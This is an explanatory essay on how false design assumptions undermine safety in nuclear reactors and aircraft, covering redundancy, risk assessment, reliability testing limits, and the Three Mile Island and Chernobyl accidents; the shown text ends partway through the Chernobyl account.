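# When the design assumptions of safety-critical systems prove false: precedents from nuclear reactors and aircraft control

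## Design assumptions and the defences built around them

Nuclear reactors and airliners are safety-critical systems, meaning that a serious failure can kill people. Neither industry can find out whether a new design is safe by running it and counting the accidents, so the manufacturer has to argue that it is safe, and a regulator has to accept the argument, before the reactor starts up or the aircraft carries passengers. Much of that argument consists of tests and calculations, but it also depends on beliefs that nobody has fully checked, such as how high the sea can rise at a coastal site or what a pilot will do in the ten seconds after an alarm. A *design assumption* is a belief of this kind about the system, its surroundings or its users.

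Engineers expect parts to break. Pumps seize and wires chafe often enough for manufacturers to calculate failure rates and fit spares. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, designers assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, and show that it would not be catastrophic.

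A false design assumption can disable every backup at once. Suppose a plant keeps four emergency pumps in a basement that its designers believed could not flood. Even if every pump passes its monthly test, a flood would stop all four, and a fifth in the same room would stop too. The pumps' reliability figures, though correct, would be irrelevant to this failure. False beliefs played a large part in several of the best-known accidents in both industries, including the Fukushima Daiichi meltdowns of 2011 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The sociologist John Downer uses the term *epistemic accident* for an accident caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false. Charles Perrow's *normal accident*, by contrast, arises from unforeseen interactions in a complex, tightly coupled system.

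### What designers take for granted

Some assumptions concern the worst earthquake, flood, gust or icing that the system will meet. The designer of a reactor may want to know the size of a flood that comes once in ten thousand years. Written records often cover only a century or so, so the size has to be extrapolated. The FAA expects manufacturers to consider the conditions that an aircraft can reasonably be expected to encounter, but only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent have already set.

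Some design assumptions concern physical behaviour, such as how fast a crack grows in a metal skin or how a reactor's power changes when its cooling water boils. Designers predict this behaviour with models, but a model that matches every measurement so far can still be wrong in conditions nobody has measured. Another assumption is that backups are independent, meaning that whatever disables the main system will not disable the backup.

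Testing also relies on an assumption, because designers infer from the behaviour of one specimen on one rig how thousands of others will behave in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

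Human response is the hardest of these to quantify, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. If pilots can recognise the warning and the required action does not overload them, the analyst may assume that they take it, in effect giving the action a probability of one. In its guidance, the FAA also asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise the warning, and to work out what happens if they act late or wrongly. People also adapt to equipment in ways that its designers did not plan for. Holloway and Johnson's *Reducing Our Ignorance* mentions the argument that anti-lock brakes encourage drivers to brake later and harder because they know the system will protect them. Emergency procedures can also rest on an unstated assumption that operators will work out what has gone wrong before they act. A *symptom-based procedure* avoids this by starting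 from measured conditions, such as a falling pressure, so operators do not need to diagnose the cause.

### Design basis, margins and backups

Designers cannot protect a plant or aircraft against everything, so they choose a set of events and conditions that it must withstand, called the *design basis*. A *beyond-design-basis event* is more severe than anything in that set, or different in kind. Such an event may be possible, but the designers have not shown that the system would survive it.

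Safety margins provide extra capacity in case designers have misjudged the conditions a system must withstand. If a bracket carries 10 tonnes in service and breaks at 15, underestimating the load by a few tonnes does no harm. The FAA lists margins among its design techniques as a provision for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", so they are one of the few defences meant specifically for what designers don't know. They work best where damage increases gradually with stress. A sea wall, by contrast, may keep a site dry up to five metres of water and let in a flood at five and a half. Engineers call a point where slightly worse conditions suddenly make the outcome much worse a cliff edge. Margins are even less suited to software because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, programs fail on specific and non-obvious combinations of events, with no identifiable stress that a designer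 could over-provide for.

*Redundancy* means having more than one component or system able to perform the same function. If a pump fails to start one time in a thousand, two pumps will both fail one time in a million, as long as the failures are independent. This calculation does not hold for a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or shared weakness disables several supposedly independent components. A cable fire caused such a failure at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, as did a burst engine on United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

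A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure. If there is a one in a thousand chance at any given moment that the backup has already failed, and the main system fails once in a million flight hours, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour. If a failed backup goes unnoticed for ten times as long, that chance becomes roughly ten times higher, although neither part has become less reliable. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that tightened the American requirements from September 2024, the earlier regulations did not prevent certification of an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophic accident.

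### Defence in depth

*Defence in depth* goes further than duplicating equipment. It puts successive layers of protection between a fault and the public, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes the standards that many national nuclear regulators adopt, treats it as a fundamental principle. The layers have to cope with more than broken machinery: the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) includes failures of behaviour and organisation among those that other levels should correct or compensate for. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) works with five levels:

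1. Prevention. Conservative design and careful construction keep the plant from departing from normal operation.
2. Control of abnormal operation. Instruments detect a departure, and control systems bring the plant back.
3. Control of accidents within the design basis. Emergency systems shut the reactor down and cool it, for instance after a pipe breaks.
4. Control of severe accidents. Operators use further equipment and procedures to limit damage to the core and keep the containment building intact.
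5. Emergency response outside the plant. The authorities shelter or evacuate people once a serious release has happened or looks likely.

The levels protect a series of physical barriers around the radioactive material. In a typical water-cooled reactor, these barriers are the fuel pellet, its metal cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment building.

The five levels are independent only if no single assumption underlies several of them. If the pumps for level 3 and the emergency equipment for level 4 stand on the same ground, and designers relied on one flood estimate to judge that ground high enough, an error in that estimate undermines both levels. In a training course on its design standard, the IAEA (2024) says that independence matters most between the provisions for levels 3 and 4. Aircraft designers have no official set of levels like this, but the FAA lists eleven techniques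 for fail-safe design, from physical separation to crew procedures, and warns that one alone is seldom adequate.

### Putting numbers on accidents

*Probabilistic risk assessment* uses sequences of events and the failure rates of the parts involved to estimate how often accidents will happen. The analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches on whether each successive safeguard works, then multiplies the probabilities along each path.

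Suppose a plant loses its grid connection once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500 (0.0004). In nine out of ten of those double failures, engineers restore the grid before the core overheats.

| After the grid fails | Probability | Outcome | Times per year |
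|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel starts | 0.9996 | Safe | 0.04998 |
| Neither starts; grid returns in time | 0.0004 × 0.9 | Safe | 0.000018 |
| Neither starts; grid does not return in time | 0.0004 × 0.1 | Core damage | 0.000002 |

The tree gives a core damage frequency of once in 500,000 years. If, in one grid failure out of a hundred, the storm that brought down the power lines also disables both diesels, the estimate rises about 26-fold, to once in roughly 19,000 years, with no change in the quality of the generators. The analyst can add a known common cause to the tree as another branch, but a cause the analyst overlooks adds nothing to the total, and the result looks just as precise without it.

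Real assessments contain many more sequences than this. They are useful even when nobody trusts the final figure, because they show which failures contribute most to the risk. But the figure is valid only if the tree is complete and the branches are as independent as the analyst believed.

### How rare an aircraft failure has to be

Aviation regulators rank each aircraft failure by its worst effect, and this *failure classification* determines how rare the failure has to be. The FAA uses four classes with target rates and a fifth, with no limit, for failures that don't affect safety.

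| Class | Worst effect | Target rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

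The classification is a judgment, often about how well pilots will cope. An engineer who ranks a catastrophic failure as major loosens the target by a factor of ten thousand, and everyone who later relies on that ranking repeats the error.

The one-in-a-billion figure came from a chain of rough assumptions. According to the FAA, the British authorities who certified Concorde in the 1960s put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million hours for all accidents caused by systems. Checking every hazard against a joint ceiling proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or one in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since.

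The figure comes with two qualifications. A single failure must not be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability, and the calculation alone is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen.

There are good reasons to set the target this low. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that fails once in a billion hours has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all hundred of the assumed catastrophic failures occurred at exactly the maximum allowed rate, that fleet would suffer about nine of them in the same period. However, it is difficult to confirm that a system meets the target.

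### What failure-free testing can show

If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). When λ is 3/T, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. An engineer who has seen no failures in T hours of testing can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/T, but cannot make a stronger claim from the test alone.

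Lowering that bound to one in a billion requires 3 billion failure-free hours. A single unit running continuously would need about 340,000 years to accumulate them, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches the same conclusion for a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

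Littlewood and Strigini argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and watches it run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will run for as long again. The observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure to give even odds on a billion more.

Faster testing can shorten the trials enough for a few systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month, but can process each input in a tenth of a second during testing, would need only 16 days of tests. A flight control computer takes ten or more inputs every second, so its testing can't be sped up much. Computers have since become far cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, grant that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The results still depend on the assumption that the tests are representative,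 because the simulated setting may not be faithful, and the software that marks the answers right or wrong may itself be incorrect.

Another approach is to test the parts separately and multiply their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each output, each of which fails once in a million runs, with one run every second. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they do not, it could be as high as about one in a hundred. Almost all of the claimed reliability therefore depends on the assumption of independence, which testing cannot establish. If two programs actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of continuous running would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took that as proof of independence could overstate the system's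 reliability more than three-hundredfold. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable, though unprovable, assumption for electrically isolated, well-shielded hardware, but not for design errors.

A good track record gives limited assurance about the next product. If a development method has succeeded on all ten earlier products, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next at 11 in 12. That is far too low when failure would be catastrophic. In another example, an engineer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

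The rest of the confidence therefore comes from assumptions, some of them well supported. Designers change proven designs in small steps, keep them simple where they can, and rely on *service experience*, the record of how a design has behaved in actual use. The FAA defends the Concorde-era numbers on the ground that aircraft certified under them have turned out acceptably safe. That is good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence about any particular new design, because somebody has to decide whether the old record applies to it. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. They know of no measure of similarity that would settle the question.

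### Writing the assumptions down

Because so much depends on these assumptions, people need to be able to see them. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the plant with two diesels, it might include the claim that the core stays cool after a grid failure, start-up tests of each generator as evidence, and the explicit assumption that no storm will disable both. A reviewer can then challenge that assumption. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability is of little use unless it specifies the respects and conditions it covers.

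Aircraft certification has moved some way in this direction. In 2014 the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA give its engineers written guidance and training, so that manufacturers' safety assessments for new technology would fully identify and justify their assumptions. The FAA's 2024 guidance asks manufacturers to do this. Where a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, it should build in extra caution or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were somewhat wrong. Neither remedy helps with an assumption that nobody noticed making, and Holloway and Johnson's list of research topics includes how to recognise that a system in operation has departed from what its designers assumed.

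Experts disagree about how much confidence a system deserves for having met a given software standard. Holloway and Johnson observe that some respected people will answer "none at all", and equally respected people "beyond a reasonable doubt". Experts also disagree about how to treat the probability of design errors. Some practitioners want to stop using such probabilities altogether because they think they invite self-delusion. Others reason that since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, regulators are right to certify systems on good practice without that demonstration.

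Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They would keep the probabilities and state how much confidence in each claim is justified, even when the answer is embarrassing. In 1993 they had already set out three options for when confidence falls short: put the system into service knowing this, keep it out of service, or relax the requirement at first and treat the decision as a political one about acceptable risk.

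## Three Mile Island, 1979: a small leak the operators could not recognise

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, and about half of the reactor core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Three Mile Island Accident*, this was the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The emergency pumps worked that morning and could have kept the core under water, but the operators cut them back because they believed the reactor had too much water.

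### The largest break and the smaller ones

The reactor was a pressurized-water reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. Pumps drove water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which kept it liquid at more than 300°C. The hot water then passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, called feedwater, and the steam drove the turbine. A pipe connected the reactor circuit to a tall tank called the pressurizer, which held water with a cushion of steam above it. Operators controlled the pressure by heating or cooling that cushion. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank let steam out.

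Nuclear fuel continues to produce heat after the reactor shuts down, at about 6 percent of full power in the first seconds and about 1 percent a few hours later. That is enough to melt the core if the cooling water drains away. In the early 1970s, American engineers and regulators argued mostly about the worst leak they could imagine, a complete break in the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, which was nearly a metre across. Federal rules from 1974 required manufacturers to analyse a range of breaks up to that size, but the largest break got most of the attention.

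Designers assumed that a plant able to survive the largest break could survive smaller ones. That was a sensible assumption about the equipment, and the equipment at Three Mile Island bore it out, because the emergency pumps could supply more water than the stuck valve let out. But a small leak can last for hours, which gives operators time to interfere, whereas a large break empties the circuit in under a minute, so automatic systems have to do everything. Analysts did calculate the effects of small breaks, but they assumed the operators would leave the emergency pumps running.

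The plant had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor vessel, so operators used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole cooling circuit held. Their instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, which operators call "going solid". A full pressurizer has no cushion of steam, so a slight change in water volume can raise the pressure sharply and damage the pipes. This was good advice in most situations, but nobody had trained the operators for a leak at the top of the pressurizer. During such a leak, the pressurizer level can rise while the circuit empties.

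### 28 March 1979

At about 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because of maintenance work on a blocked water purifier. The turbine shut down. With no feedwater to carry away heat, the pressure in the reactor circuit rose, and three seconds later the relief valve opened as intended. The reactor shut itself down five seconds after that. The pressure dropped, and around 13 seconds into the accident the control system cut power to the relief valve to close it, but the valve stayed open.

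The light for the relief valve on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light was wired to show whether the valve had electrical power, so it went out when the control system commanded the valve to close, whether or not the valve actually closed. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, had added the light after the same valve failed in 1978.

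Backup feedwater pumps had started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed. An operator noticed this and opened them eight minutes into the accident. The delay probably made little difference to the core, but the problem distracted the crew at a critical time.

After two minutes the falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which forced about 3,800 litres of water a minute into the reactor circuit. The water level in the pressurizer was climbing fast because, as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer and out through the open valve. The operators took the rising level to mean that the pressurizer was about to fill completely with water, or "go solid". Less than five minutes into the accident they shut down one injection pump and reduced the other to a small fraction of its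 flow.

The operators had other clues. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so they were used to high readings there. Water was collecting on the floor of the containment building. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes, with no way to separate the urgent ones from the rest, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind.

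The pumps that circulated the reactor's water began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. To protect them, the operators switched off two pumps 73 minutes into the accident and the other two at 100 minutes. The steam and water then separated, and the top of the core was soon out of the water. At 6:22 a.m. a shift supervisor who had just come in suspected that the relief valve was leaking and had someone close a second valve in the same line. This stopped the leak, but more than a third of the coolant had already escaped, and nobody restored full injection for roughly another hour.

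By then the metal cladding around the fuel was reacting with steam, which produced hydrogen and more heat. The computer could report core temperatures only up to about 370°C and printed question marks above that. Technicians measured some sensors by hand and got a few readings above 1,300°C and others that were far too low. A supervisor dismissed them all as unreliable. Early that afternoon hydrogen burned inside the containment building, which withstood a jump in pressure to about two atmospheres above normal.

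Investigators took years to find out how bad the damage was. Mitchell Rogovin, who led the NRC's special inquiry, reported in January 1980 that a substantial amount of fuel would have melted if the leak had continued for another 30 to 60 minutes. In 1982 engineers lowered a camera into the reactor and found an empty space where the top of the core had been. Later work showed that about half of the core had melted and that roughly 20 tonnes of it had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel, which did not give way.

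### The earlier warnings

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, almost the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The plant lost feedwater, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose and the operators turned off emergency injection. They worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes and closed the second valve. The reactor was new and running at only 9 percent of full power, so the fuel was producing little heat and was not damaged.

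Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood how lucky this was. Joseph Kelly, who had investigated the event at Davis-Besse, proposed in November 1977 that the company give its customers clearer instructions about when to stop injection. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the point in February 1978 and warned that at a plant running at full power, the same actions could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Colleagues in the department that wrote to customers worried that keeping the pumps on would fill the pressurizer completely with water, and their question was still unanswered when the accident happened.

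Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, reached a similar conclusion by studying very small breaks in Babcock & Wilcox reactors rather than the events at Davis-Besse. He showed that the pressurizer could look full while the reactor was losing water, so an operator who trusted the level might turn off injection too early. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox in the spring of 1978. An NRC reviewer who had seen a draft wrote an internal note on the misleading level, but the agency did not send it to the plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had been worried about Davis-Besse for months, finally met two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

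WASH-1400, the 1975 risk study that Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the NRC, was the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants, and it also gave warning of small leaks. For the pressurized-water reactor it examined, it estimated the yearly chance of a pipe break at about one in a thousand for the smallest class and about one in ten thousand for the largest. It found that small leaks contributed far more to the risk of a core melt than the large breaks at the centre of the licensing debate.

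WASH-1400 did not predict Three Mile Island. It examined a Westinghouse plant, and the relief valves on Babcock & Wilcox reactors opened much more often because the manufacturer had set them to open at a lower pressure than the pressure that shut down the reactor. It also did not foresee how a rising water level would mislead a crew. But anyone who used the study to set priorities would have given more weight to small leaks, equipment upsets and operator error, as a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the NRC in 1978. The group also criticised the study for understating its uncertainties. When the NRC responded in January 1979, most of the attention went to its decision to stop endorsing the study's overall risk estimates.

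None of this reached the control room operators. Operating plants sent the NRC thousands of reports of unusual events, but nobody had the job of picking out the few that mattered to other plants. Babcock & Wilcox had no strong procedure for turning an engineer's concern into an instruction to customers. NRC reviewers tended to treat the Davis-Besse event as a problem with one plant's equipment, and because the fuel was unharmed, the event seemed to show that the design could handle such a failure.

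### How much was the operators' fault

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that inappropriate operator action was the main reason a minor incident became a serious accident, and that the event would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. It attributed the crew's actions to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The commission thought the industry and the NRC had come to believe that the plants were safe enough, and had concentrated on equipment at the expense of the people using it. Rogovin's inquiry likewise concluded that the main weaknesses were in management. Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the Kemeny commission, later made the accident his leading example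 of what he called a "normal accident".

General Public Utilities, the parent company of the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, argued in court that the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had learned of the danger from the earlier incident at Davis-Besse and not passed on a warning. Babcock & Wilcox replied that the operators had broken existing procedures, including an instruction to close off the relief valve line when the pipe got too hot. The companies settled during the trial in 1983. Both claims seem to be correct. A more suspicious crew could have caught the leak, as the one at Davis-Besse eventually did. However, crews at both plants had turned off the same pumps for the same reason, which is hard to explain by individual carelessness.

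### From naming the event to reading the symptoms

The emergency procedures of the time were event-based, meaning that operators first identified the accident and then opened the procedure for it. This was based on the assumption that they could identify the accident correctly, within minutes, from their instruments.

During the leak at Three Mile Island, the crew saw the pressure falling and looked for an event that matched. The procedure for a loss of coolant described falling pressure together with a falling pressurizer level. Because the level was rising, the crew ruled out a loss of coolant and turned to the limit on pressurizer level, which called for less injection. The core lost its water even though each step was reasonable given the one before it.

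In a symptom-based procedure for the same leak, the most useful symptom is how far the water is from boiling, which depends only on its pressure and temperature. Suppose the hottest water in the circuit is at 305°C, and the procedure requires full injection whenever the water is less than 30°C below its boiling point.

| Pressure (bar) | Boiling point | Margin | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 342°C | 37 degrees | Crew may reduce it |
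| 110 | 318°C | 13 degrees | Full flow |
| 92 | 305°C | None: the water starts to boil | Full flow |

As the pressure falls past about 137 bar, the margin drops below 30 degrees and the crew keeps the pumps at full flow, even if the pressurizer looks full. They don't need to know whether a pipe has cracked or a valve has stuck open. They can look for the leak while the core stays covered, and reduce the flow once the margin is back above 30 degrees.

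The crew at Three Mile Island had both pressure and temperature readings, but no display that combined them and no instruction to combine them themselves. After the accident, the NRC required plants to install a display of the margin to boiling and to rewrite their emergency procedures. The manufacturers rewrote the procedures in different ways. Westinghouse kept some procedures for particular events and added continuous checks on a few functions that matter in any accident, such as cooling the core, so that a crew that had misdiagnosed the event would still find out that the core was in danger.

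Symptom-based procedures also depend on assumptions. The instruments must be right, the designers must have picked the right symptoms, and the crew must follow the instructions even when doing so is expensive. These assumptions were tested at Davis-Besse in June 1985, when the plant lost all its feedwater and the relief valve stuck open again. This time an operator promptly closed the second valve. But the procedure also called for drastic cooling, in which the crew injects water into the reactor circuit and deliberately releases it through the relief valve. The shift supervisor held off because he expected to get feedwater back soon and the procedure would have contaminated the containment building. He got it back in time.

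### Control rooms, INPO and the evidence of improvement

The NRC also required plants to show the actual position of relief valves, to measure core temperatures over a much wider range and to review their control rooms for features that could lead to mistakes. New displays brought the most important readings together in one place. Babcock & Wilcox plants reversed the order of two pressure settings, so that as pressure rose the reactor would shut down before the relief valve opened. This probably helped as much as any display, because the valve would open less often and have fewer chances to stick. The control-room reviews took years, and during the 1985 event at Davis-Besse an operator trying to start the backup feedwater pressed the wrong pair of buttons and cut off both steam generators.

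American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 so that warnings would not be lost again. INPO analyses events at individual plants and tells the others what to do about them. It also sends teams to inspect each plant and gives confidential ratings to the utility's chief executive. Each utility had reason to care how the others performed, because another meltdown anywhere in the country could have closed all their plants. The NRC created its own office to study operating experience and put Michelson in charge of it.

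In the summer of 1979, Oak Ridge National Laboratory began a related programme to search past events for precursors, incidents that could have led to severe core damage if more had gone wrong. Its first major report, in June 1982, covered the years 1969 to 1979. It implied one severe core damage accident every few hundred reactor-years, where WASH-1400 had estimated one core melt about every 20,000. INPO objected that the new figure was far too high. Some of the difference was due to hindsight, because the events included Three Mile Island itself.

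The NRC, judging its own work, says that the changes after the accident significantly enhanced reactor safety. Some independent evidence supports this. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often begin with the kind of upset that started this accident, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. But utilities lose money whenever a reactor stops, so they had reasons to reduce shutdowns that had nothing to do with INPO. Plants may also fail to act on the warnings shared with them. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only its thin stainless lining. The NRC had written to plants about this kind of corrosion 14 years earlier.

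The absence of another meltdown in the United States is weaker evidence that the risk fell than it looks. American water-cooled power reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident and have run for about 4,500 since. If the risk had never changed, and exactly one meltdown was going to happen in those 5,000 reactor-years, the chance of it happening in the first 500 would still be about one in ten.

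## Chernobyl, 1986: an emergency shutdown that raised the power

The emergency shutdown system at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine probably helped to destroy the reactor, whereas the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island would have protected the core if the crew had left them on. At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an operator pressed the button that drives the control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power climbing fast, and within ten seconds the core was bursting apart. About 30 workers and firefighters died in the following months.

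The operators wrongly assumed that the emergency shutdown button would shut the reactor down from any state it could get into. The institute that designed the reactor had known for more than two years that control rods entering the core could briefly raise the power.

### Reactivity, steam and xenon

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. *Reactivity* measures how far this chain reaction is from balance. The power is steady at zero reactivity, rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Less than 1 percent of the neutrons, a share physicists call β (beta), emerge seconds late. This delay normally slows any rise in power enough for people and machines to control it. If reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

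Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which water boils in more than 1,600 separate tubes running through a stack of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. In most Western reactors the water slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the chain reaction. In an RBMK the graphite keeps slowing neutrons when the water boils, and the water mainly absorbs them. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, so more steam can raise the power, which makes more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the *void coefficient* is the change in reactivity for a given change in the amount of steam.

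This coefficient rose as the reactor aged. A new core contained about 200 fixed absorbers, which operators removed as the fuel burned up, so water accounted for a growing share of neutron absorption. At Leningrad, the first RBMK plant, the measured coefficient rose from −0.22β with 211 absorbers to +5.1β with 32.

The designers had calculated that if the core lost all its water, reactivity would rise to about +2β and then turn negative, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave about +5β, which meant a runaway reaction. These figures come from a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 report is an annex to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The commission put the error down partly to outdated Soviet computers. It also found that the designers had no calculations or measurements of the coefficient below half power.

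Xenon made the reactor harder to control at low power. Splitting uranium produces iodine, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. At steady high power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. If operators reduce the power, the remaining iodine keeps turning into xenon, but there are fewer neutrons to destroy it. This "xenon poisoning" pushes the power down further, and operators have to pull out control rods to compensate.

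### How a rod going in could add reactivity

Most of the control rods had a neutron-absorbing section about 5 metres long, with graphite hanging below it. When operators raised a rod, the graphite took the absorber's place in the core and kept water out of the channel, which increased the difference in neutron absorption between a lowered rod and a raised one. But the core was 7 metres high and the graphite only about 4.5, so a fully raised rod left 1.25 metres of water above the graphite and another 1.25 metres below it.

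| Part of the channel | Rod fully raised | Rod lowered by 1.25 m | Local reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1.25 m | Water | Absorber | Falls sharply |
| Next 1.25 m | Graphite | Water | Falls slightly |
| Next 3.25 m | Graphite | Graphite | No change |
| Bottom 1.25 m | Water | Graphite | Rises |

The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so this first stage took about three seconds, and full insertion took 18.

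Usually the absorber entering at the top reduced reactivity more than the graphite arriving at the bottom increased it. But an RBMK core was so large that distant parts affected each other only weakly, and heavy xenon poisoning in the middle could make the top and bottom behave almost like separate reactors. Shutting down the top then did little to slow the reaction at the bottom. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that inserting the rods added reactivity across a wide range of conditions in which the neutron flux dipped in the middle of the core, and reduced it, as intended, when the flux peaked there.

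The effect of an emergency shutdown therefore depended heavily on how many rods were already in the core. A rod lowered by more than 1.25 metres has already pushed the water out from under its graphite, and its absorber is deep enough that a small further movement has a large effect. Operators tracked this with the *operating reactivity margin*, which expresses the absorption still available from the rods in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. Calculations made after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, the emergency system cut reactivity strongly. With 15, it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds, and with 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. A low margin also raised the void coefficient, because with fewer rods in the core, water accounted for more of the absorption.

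The operators had no gauge for the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

### The test of 26 April

The test was meant to check the designers' assumption that, if the plant lost outside electricity, the turbine, still spinning under its own momentum, could power important pumps for a short time. Nobody had demonstrated this before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the power had faded too quickly in a test the year before, and the crew was now trying a new voltage regulator.

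The crew began lowering the power early on 25 April, but at 2 p.m. the regional grid controller asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at about half power until late that evening. At 12:28 a.m. the power suddenly fell to about 30 megawatts, out of a maximum of 3,200, for reasons investigators never fully established. Xenon built up, and the crew pulled out more rods to raise the power again. They reached only 200 megawatts, and the test plan called for at least 700, but they decided to go ahead. Engineers worked out only after the accident that the margin had been equivalent to 8 rods. The water entering the bottom of the core was about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power there would produce a lot of steam.

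At 1:23:04 the crew cut off steam to the turbine. The pumps that the turbine was powering slowed, and water flow through the core fell by 10 to 15 percent. The commission found no rise in power over the next half minute, and it could not establish why the operator pressed the shutdown button. As the rods moved in, the power shifted to the bottom of the core and surged. Fuel broke up and burst some of the tubes, which turned more water to steam and added more reactivity. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst tubes. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne lid, tearing the other tubes, and the rods jammed about halfway down.

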